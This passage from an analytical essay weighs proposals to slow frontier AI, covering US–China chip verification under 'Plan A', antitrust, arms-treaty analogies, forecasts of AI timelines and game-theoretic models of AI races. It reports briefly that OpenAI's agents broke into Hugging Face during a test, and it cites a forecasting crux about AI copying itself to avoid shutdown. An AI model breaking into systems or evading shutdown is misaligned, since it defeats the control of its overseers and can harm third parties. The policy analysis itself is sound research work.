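Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. For example, a model that divides text into longer pieces makes fewer but harder predictions. The laboratories could agree on a common text and method. Showing that a given perplexity corresponds to a given level of danger would be harder, because later training can greatly improve a model's ability to do long tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

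OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. In its proposal for common standards, it cites the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason why cautious developers need rivals to follow the same rules, according to UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). But the article notes that OpenAI describes neither the government's role nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A developer willing to stop when the proposal says it should therefore has little reason so far to believe that its rivals will stop too.

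### How Plan A would work

Plan A tries to solve that problem between countries as well as companies. It starts with chips, because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of them and few factories can make them. The US and China would jointly control the supply and track where the chips go. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the scenario, says the system would track 98.5% of chips through audited sites called "whitesites", leaving 1.5% that could stay hidden.

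The two countries would then open their declared data centres to each other's inspectors, who would have to establish that the centres are doing only what their owners declare. Devices on or beside the chips could help by reporting the type of computation without revealing a company's code. The inspectors would also have to establish that no large undeclared data centres exist, and chip sales, electricity use, satellite pictures and whistleblowers could help with that. If six independent methods would each miss a violation 30% of the time, all six would miss it less than 0.1% of the time. Real methods would not be fully independent, because a government that deceived one set of inspectors would be trying to deceive the others too.

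The summary calls this verification "trustless" because each side can check the other without having to believe it. The technology would take one to two years to develop, so the countries would need a cruder arrangement in the meantime. The plan also assumes that computing power that nobody can track will not become feasible for about ten years.

With the checks in place, AI would still advance quickly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, both countries would pause at the same level of ability, roughly that of a human genius, and use the time for alignment research. They would later deploy millions of systems at that level. Superintelligence would not arrive until 2040. In this scenario, new algorithms are held back and most progress comes from additional computing power, which inspectors can count.

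The deal is also reversible. Neither country destroys its chips or data centres, so either can start racing again if it finds the other cheating. A government may find it easier to sign an agreement that it can leave, and a country considering cheating knows that the other would soon resume racing too. But if the agreement collapsed, both countries would resume the race with far more computing power than they had when they stopped.

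AI Futures Project also sketches a stricter Plan S, which would aim for a much longer delay, and thinks it might be even better. One version would dismantle the supply chain for AI chips. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would then be more dangerous than under Plan A, because under Plan A the two governments would openly own far more.

Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes the scenario as a test of whether these policies could survive geopolitics, company incentives and covert projects. The test is limited because the people who recommend the policies also decided what happens in the story. The scenario is more useful for finding missing steps than for judging whether governments would take them.

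### Would Washington and Beijing sign?

As the trailing country, China has an interest in a tie, which should make it easier to persuade than the US, but Amodei's plan does not offer one. He wants pacing to preserve America's lead, and he proposes keeping export controls on chips while holding talks with China. Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote that the purpose of Amodei's call was to hold back China's AI and keep the US dominant. China's government could believe everything Amodei says about the danger and still refuse terms that would leave China permanently behind.

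Plan A offers China much more, since both countries would stop at the same ceiling. This makes it harder to sell in Washington, because the president wants to win. In the calculation above, the side that is ahead has no reason to accept a tie if it sees little added danger in racing. The plan therefore depends on American leaders becoming much more worried than they are now. Kokotajlo considers a verified slowdown of this general kind unlikely.

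The best reply to the objection about mistrust is that hostile governments can still make agreements if they can verify compliance. They can also start with something less ambitious than Plan A. In September the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei welcomed. A hotline doesn't slow development, but it lets officials on both sides learn about accidents that might persuade them to do more.

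### Antitrust law

Even if American AI companies all want to slow down, antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, especially agreements to supply less. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to release their next models six months late, customers could argue that they had conspired to withhold better products. Infobae reports that Amodei wants the US government to grant an exemption so that competitors can discuss common limits.

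Altman replied in September that companies need not wait for an exemption or a new law to start showing that they are acting safely. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he cites as an example the safety cases OpenAI now writes before training runs that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. He thinks companies will need the government's help mainly with international coordination.

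Altman is right that a company can raise its own standards without consulting a rival, but this doesn't solve the problem OpenAI complained about in November, that caution had put it at a disadvantage. The steps each company takes alone most clearly avoid antitrust trouble, but they are also the ones a rival can exploit.

A law that made every frontier developer wait would avoid both problems, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other. This may be the strongest practical argument for Amodei's move from voluntary coordination to legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects for a law to change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

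David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would protect it from competitors. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view. Even if Sacks is right about the motive, a rule that slows all the leading companies could make development less rushed. The accusation matters mainly because it could reduce votes for the law.

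### What happened to arms treaties

According to Infobae, Amodei thinks an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement is only just possible, and compares it to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles. The US and the Soviet Union reached those agreements while they had thousands of missiles pointed at each other, so countries don't have to be friendly to agree on limits. But arms control agreements don't always take effect or last. The US Senate never ratified the second SALT treaty, the US left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic warheads expired in February 2026.

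A temporary agreement can still be useful. The treaty on missile defences lasted thirty years, three times as long as the delay in Plan A. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement says the group expects its own treaty to fail eventually, and wants alignment research to get ahead of the rest of AI research before then.

The comparison with missiles may still make Plan A look easier to enforce than it would be. A country that secretly built twenty extra missiles in 1975 would not have changed the balance of power. A country that secretly passed Plan A's ceiling could use its new system to build a better one, and might gain an advantage before inspectors understood what had happened. Countries would therefore be more tempted to cheat, and there would be less time to respond.

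The first SALT agreement froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States and the Soviet Union then put more warheads on their missiles. An agreement that limits the number of chips could fail in the same way if developers learned to get much more out of each chip.

### Algorithms that need few chips

One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement argues that if researchers can share ideas freely, somebody may publish a learning method so efficient that it produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. Inspecting giant data centres would then achieve little, he says.

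As a rough guide, if the 1.5% of chips outside Plan A's tracking system are as good as the declared ones, a secret method would have to be about 66 times as efficient (98.5 ÷ 1.5) for them to match all the declared chips combined. But a covert project only has to get past the ceiling at which everyone else has stopped, and that might take a much smaller improvement.

How this risk changes over time depends on where the hidden chips come from. If they are old chips that inspectors failed to find, they will wear out and become a smaller share of the total as tracked factories produce more. If they come from a secret factory, the hidden stock could keep growing.

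Defenders of Plan A reply that it includes substantial measures to slow algorithmic progress. One reader also estimates in a comment thread that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, a small group with a clever idea would struggle to develop it. The figure is an opinion, but much of the disagreement about chip controls depends on whether it is roughly right.

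Holding back algorithms while building more data centres carries its own risk, because if someone did find an easy improvement, there would be far more chips to run it on. A contributor to the project from Lightcone would instead have governments tightly restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly under that constraint.

The commenter who raised the objection would go further and make it a serious crime to pass on advanced AI research, much as the US has restricted knowledge about radar and nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials would work permanently in each other's laboratories to reassure each other. One of Plan A's writers is open to this if there is enough political will, but worries that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether a system is safe.

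Another reader asked what would happen if these officials watched a laboratory discover the efficient method. Both governments would then know how to build superintelligence, and either could do so on chips that no inspector could find. The agreement would survive only if each government feared misalignment enough to refuse to run the system even when it believed the other might.

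## The case that slow progress will leave time

An agreement to slow AI down is unnecessary if the transition will take decades anyway. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for a slow transition in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to change society as those did, with organisations slowly learning to use it and people staying in control.

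Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, so that society can absorb failures and recover from them. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They offer no figures for the formula, and in a July 2024 essay listed in *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, they argue that probabilities of existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy.

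### From a new method to a changed economy

The argument depends on separating stages that people often group together as "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, and adoption puts the products to use. In a slide version of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and early adoption is individuals using it to make simple apps. Adaptation, the last stage, might bring software made for one person's needs.

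Different things limit the speed of each stage. A laboratory can train a better model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, retrain staff, change how departments work together and settle who is liable for mistakes. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and organised workers.

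Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. After an experience like that, a hospital has good reason to adopt the next tool slowly.

None of this requires models to stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive model doesn't refute their view.

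AI should probably spread fastest in the software industry, which makes it a good test. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that a year earlier many people had expected output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since roughly reached that point. He finds that they ship software moderately faster, that the benefit to users remains unclear, and that they still need engineers. But a year is a short time to judge by, and under his own theory the larger effects would come later.

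*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may well be so, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

### Doubts about today's methods

Other sceptics doubt that the invention itself will come quickly. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that researchers need systems that learn how the physical world behaves. If he is right, laboratories could race and still have to wait for a discovery whose timing nobody can plan.

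Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects current AI research to succeed but to take about a decade. According to FutureSearch (2025), when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in October 2025 what the bottlenecks were, he answered "Actually making it work". FutureSearch had helped with the timeline forecast for *AI 2027* and predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the scenario's other forecasters thought. Karpathy's doubts about coding agents have held up less well than his general point about reliability, since Claude now writes a lot of code at Anthropic.

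Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. He estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple version of the idea, each unit of progress produces a further *r* units, those produce *r*² more, and so on. The total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

for any *r* below 1. If the loop has a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs, *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback adds only 11–25% to progress. At *r* = 1 the sum has no limit. Naam published this in September 2026, two months before METR's report on Anthropic, and warned that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be next.

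### What the timeline forecasts are about

The AI Futures Project's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), puts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The forecast also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both estimates assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, so someone who expects a treaty to slow it could accept them and still expect later dates.

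A much larger group gives much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. In April and May, the institute asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Its definition requires a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

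The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does. Newspapers tend to report only the date. Half of 80% is 40%, so the two estimates together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

In July 2026, the median forecast on the website Metaculus for the arrival of "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a few tests of conversation, reasoning, school mathematics and video games, was August 2028. On a separate question about a stricter version, which also has to assemble a model car from instructions, the median was October 2032. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked them to assume that science continues without major disruption.

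| Forecast | What has to happen | Assumption | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers replace the best human ones | No large deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | No large deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes four tests | None | 2028 |
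| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI passes harder tests, including a robotic one | None | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that affordable AI beats strong professionals | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisturbed | 2047 |
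| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | Science continues undisturbed | 2116 |

The two AI Impacts dates are 69 years apart, even though the questions are nearly the same. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply ought to be able to do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. Apparently, either the wording led researchers to picture different things or they had no settled view. Metaculus forecasts are about four years later for harder tests.

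But definitions can't explain the largest disagreement. AI Futures counts white-collar work as automated only when a system can beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, a higher standard of ability than the institute's 90th-percentile professional. Yet its forecasters give roughly even odds of reaching that standard before 2028, more than twenty years ahead of the panel. The panel's extra conditions about price, sale and agreement might account for a few of those years. The panel also answered before METR's November report, but in August Kokotajlo was already giving even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

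Experts on the panel also disagree on the same questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Even people who expect rapid progress differ. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

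The transition could still be fast even if AGI arrives late. The same experts who gave 2050 for AGI also gave a 24% chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 will be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. Together, these make about a one in three chance of an effect far larger than electricity's within fourteen years.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

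Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would advance. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to benchmark results that later occurred, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

The institute's 2026 panel came closer, but still underestimated the pace of progress. It forecast how long a software task an AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model to its chart that managed 3.1 hours.

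The AI Futures Project's forecasts have erred in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows that by April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

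Then METR's report on Anthropic appeared. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. The group deserves credit for changing its mind in public, but its forecast has moved by years in both directions within twelve months and will probably move again.

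The August forecast shows why small changes in the evidence matter so much. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use a simple model in which *u* is how many times faster engineers write code with AI than without it. They assume that *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, so after *t* months

*u* = 1 + (*u*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Kokotajlo's central guesses are that *u* is 2 today, that *d*, the doubling time of *u* − 1, is 5 months, and that a company could replace its human coders when *u* reaches 20. For that, *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. An earlier METR study found that *u* was only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its method biased the result downward. Starting from 1.2 delays the date by a year, to May 2029. If *u* starts at 2 but *d* is 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff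 suggest, the date is November 2027.

*AI 2027* has been less accurate about society's response. Its forecasters call public awareness of AI their biggest error so far, because the survey they chose to measure it shows no progress. They also think China has not yet merged its AI projects into a national effort, which the scenario had happening by mid-2026. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern, in which capabilities arrive roughly on schedule and institutions lag behind.

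### Do sceptics doubt the danger or the speed?

People who expect slow progress usually also think that AI is less dangerous, and it is hard to tell which belief makes them less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the findings. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

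For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Their task was to understand why they disagreed and to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds.

The two groups hardly changed their forecasts. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants didn't attribute their changes to the other side's arguments.

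The cruxes weren't expected to narrow the disagreement much either. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each one by how far they expected its answer to bring the two groups together, weighting each possible answer by its likelihood. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. They expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

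Both groups could still learn something from the answer to that question. Most of the sceptics found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would worry them. If years passed without one, the concerned group would worry less. The participants finished before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack did not meet the crux's conditions, but it is closer to a real demonstration than anything the sceptics had seen in 2023.

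The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group's median was 40%. Some of this convergence arises because the question includes outcomes that the one about 2100 leaves out. Even so, the forecasts show that most of these sceptics don't think AI is harmless, a finding that 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights.

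The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group's 88%. The groups differed much more about when AI will displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

So speed explains a large part of the disagreement, specifically the speed at which AI turns ability into power. The sceptics thought that robotics would lag behind cognitive ability, and that killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. They also disagreed about the danger itself, expecting AI systems to develop lethal goals less often and society to respond better. Society's response depends partly on how much time it has, so beliefs about speed and danger can't be fully separated. The institute chose only 22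 people, and chose them because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common either view is.

### A rushed laboratory in a slow economy

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that hospitals, factories and government offices will adopt AI slowly, the people inside a laboratory could run out of time, because a developer can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends. Anthropic finished training its three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. The staff who have to check those models would get no extra time if the rest of the economy took twenty years to adopt AI.

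Anthropic itself seems to think it is close to this situation. Shortly before METR's report, the company disclosed in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, according to *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a Hyperdimensional essay by Dean Ball of OpenAI.

Narayanan thinks laboratories have bottlenecks too. He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, leaving people to do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to define. Those people would limit the pace and could notice when something was going wrong. He also points to a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists become more productive while science as a whole slows down. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

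METR's findings are only weak evidence against this, because the doubled pace is for well-specified tasks, the kind Narayanan expects AI to take over. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Ball reports that other sceptics attribute Anthropic's growth to its rising spending on computing power. These sceptics could still be right about the computing power used for experiments, since METR ruled out only the kind used for training.

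Narayanan doesn't claim that human bottlenecks must last. He thinks human control could break down under "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI improves itself without people, and that regulators should target it before computing power or superintelligence. Ball, who worries that fear of self-improvement will lead to bad laws, also supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. Both are therefore closer to Amodei on this point than their general outlook suggests.

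Slow adoption would still reduce the harm a misaligned system could do if a laboratory made a mistake, because AI would not yet control power stations, payments and weapons. But a system can do harm before it is adopted. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them or any institution had approved them.

A laboratory can still be rushed even if its customers adopt AI slowly. Slow adoption is therefore a better reason to lower P(catastrophe | rushed) than to lower P(rushed). Lowering P(rushed) without an agreement also requires slow progress inside the laboratories, and the case for that has to rely on LeCun's doubts about language models, Naam's estimate of the feedback loop, or Narayanan's prediction that researchers will remain hard to replace.

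## Whether competition makes developers cut safety: models and experiments

A laboratory with a rival close behind might still be careful, either because it thinks an accident would be worse than coming second or because it expects the rival to slow down too. Researchers use formal models of AI races to work out when a developer would be careful for either reason. The models show which assumptions a prediction about a developer depends on, though they can't predict what OpenAI, for example, will do next year. Some models give opposite results under assumptions that look almost identical.

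### A race decided by capability minus safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

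A team scores 1 if it wins with a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind which team wins, as long as the AI is safe. At *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. Call the lead Δ and the leader's safety level *s*. The second team can overtake by choosing slightly less safety than *s* − Δ, which would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader therefore keeps its place as long as

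*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants its own AI to be safe, so it chooses the highest safety level it can, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (*e* = 1), that level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

This is an equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. The second team chooses no safety, so the two are level on capability minus safety, and a tie goes to the leader. If the leader chose more safety, it would lose and score nothing, and if it chose less, it would still win but with a more dangerous AI. The second team can't reduce its safety below zero, and adding safety would only put it behind.

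If enmity were 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6, and the risk would fall to 40%. Full enmity is an extreme assumption, close to what Shlegeris calls "existential war". Most executives would presumably prefer a competitor's success to a disaster.

*Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong and his co-authors, compares three cases: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. It reports that more teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more information can all make disaster more likely.

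To see why information could do this, suppose that enmity is at its maximum and capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If *n* teams know nothing about these capabilities, the equilibrium safety level is 1/*n*. If they know every team's capability, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second team, which averages 1/(*n* + 1).

| Teams | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any capability | Average risk if everyone knows all of them |
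|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Teams choose a moderate level of safety when they don't know where they stand, but a team that knows it is barely ahead gives up nearly all safety. Close races are common enough that this knowledge raises the average risk. In this example, the averages in the last column are the same if each team knows only its own capability.

The risk also depends on how widely the teams' capabilities can vary. If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 0.2, two fully informed teams would run an average 93% risk of catastrophe, because the leader would seldom be far enough ahead to take many precautions and still win.

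### Companies that can react to each other

In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and can't respond to their rivals. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies that can change speed at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh start from Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development and ask when companies would do so without a government making them.

Each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the sum of its progress so far. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, also between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. There is no danger while the leading company's capability is at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate (the hazard) that may rise with the distance above it. A disaster ends both companies' profits for good. The companies in the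 model ignore harm to anyone else, so real companies that care about such harm would find pacing easier.

A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both companies race instead of keeping level with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). Both do better by keeping level with safety research if the hazard from racing is at least that large. If its rival will race anyway, a company loses more by slowing down, (1 − *g*)α of growth, because the rival doesn't slow down in return.

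These two amounts are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main result. With their illustrative values of α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is below 0.5, the companies race and can't sustain pacing. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't. In between, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. (Because the hazard can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into a constant hazard that would be equally bad for the company.)

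With a hazard of 0.9, in the middle range, and a discount rate of 3, two level companies that pace each other get a total of 0.4 for every unit of current profit, against 0.345 if they race. But if a company with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gets a short period of safety, loses its lead, and ends up with slightly less than if it had raced from the start. ÓhÉigeartaigh's complaint about talk of a race with China is strongest in this range, because the belief that a rival will race can be enough to cause a race that neither side wants.

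Faster safety research makes pacing easier. At *g* = 0.9 the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because companies that keep level with safety research give up much less growth. But a race can still sustain itself at some hazards even when safety research is nearly as fast as AI development.

Pacing also depends on where the companies start. If they are slightly above the safe level, they pause until safety research catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth and staying exposed to disaster for too long. In the model, every company can see where the safe level is, which real companies can't do.

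Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose a company can develop a model internally for a time *L* before its rival sees it. By racing in secret, it can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival can respond. In the middle range, the companies can sustain pacing only if *L* is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the values above, the limit on *L* is about 0.61, where 1 is the time a company at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. If the hazard falls to 0.6, the limit is only about 0.09. A modest drop in the danger can therefore make secrecy a much bigger obstacle to pacing.

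Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR inside each company could shorten the delay. In their model, companies can use information to catch a rival cheating and retaliate, which gives each of them a reason not to cheat. Information adds to the danger in Armstrong's model because the race ends before anyone can react, so teams can use it only to work out how little safety they can get away with. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators therefore makes more sense if the race will have many rounds than if one secret training run will decide it.

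### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes three reasons for a laboratory to hurry: it wants profits sooner, it bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and moving faster improves its odds of beating the others to a commercial prize.

In the model, three laboratories advance from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research at the start, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge accumulates with time and reduces the danger at every later stage, so a slower laboratory reaches each stage better prepared but spends longer there. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three.

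Gan works out how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. For a racing laboratory the answer is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of everything at stake. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3%. Impatience supplies 0.25 points of this and the shared danger 0.5, because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard its own research adds. The contest supplies the other 7.5. If one rule set the same speed for all three, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

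| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| The prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

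The 18 months and the 75% in the first row of the table are inputs to the model. Gan takes them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the model is not independent evidence that racing is so dangerous.

Removing the contest alone closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If the laboratories already count all the danger from their own research, removing the contest closes only the last 39%. The two motives multiply each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them. Gan averages the contest's share over both orders of removal and gets 65%. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the average is 44%, and the shared danger becomes the larger cause.

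The argument is also partly circular. Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend 50% on research, so the contest had to explain whatever part of that figure the other two motives couldn't. This assumes that the laboratories believe in the danger as the model describes it. A laboratory that privately put the risk at 5% would also race, and an outsider who thought it put the risk at 75% would wrongly conclude that it cared a great deal about the prize.

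The model is more useful for comparing policies. If only one laboratory slows to the pace set by the common rule, the others cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the overall risk falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound every laboratory. The rivals slow down somewhat, contrary to the common fear that they would speed up to take advantage.

Requiring more safety work has a similar weakness. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the racing laboratories in Gan's model would raise capability research to the remaining 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The risk would fall to about 54%, or to 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, could lower the risk but wouldn't slow the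 race.

Surprisingly, in Gan's model, if all three laboratories immediately published everything they learned about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish later and less completely, and the model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also get the findings.

### Whether more companies make it worse

Adding laboratories raises the risk in Armstrong's model and in Gan's, where the risk is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four. In Gan's main case, each newcomer brings its own computing power but doesn't change the total danger at a given speed. If each newcomer instead adds its own danger, the laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

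In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Companies can expect to gain from achieving AGI if there are fewer of them than some critical number, but above that number they race even though they can expect to lose from achieving it. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety can be good or bad, depending on whether there are more or fewer companies than the critical number.

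Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. Their results give some support to the better ending of *AI 2027*, in which the government gives OpenBrain its American rivals' computing power. But that would also leave one company with enormous power, which is a different danger.

### A loss that everyone shares

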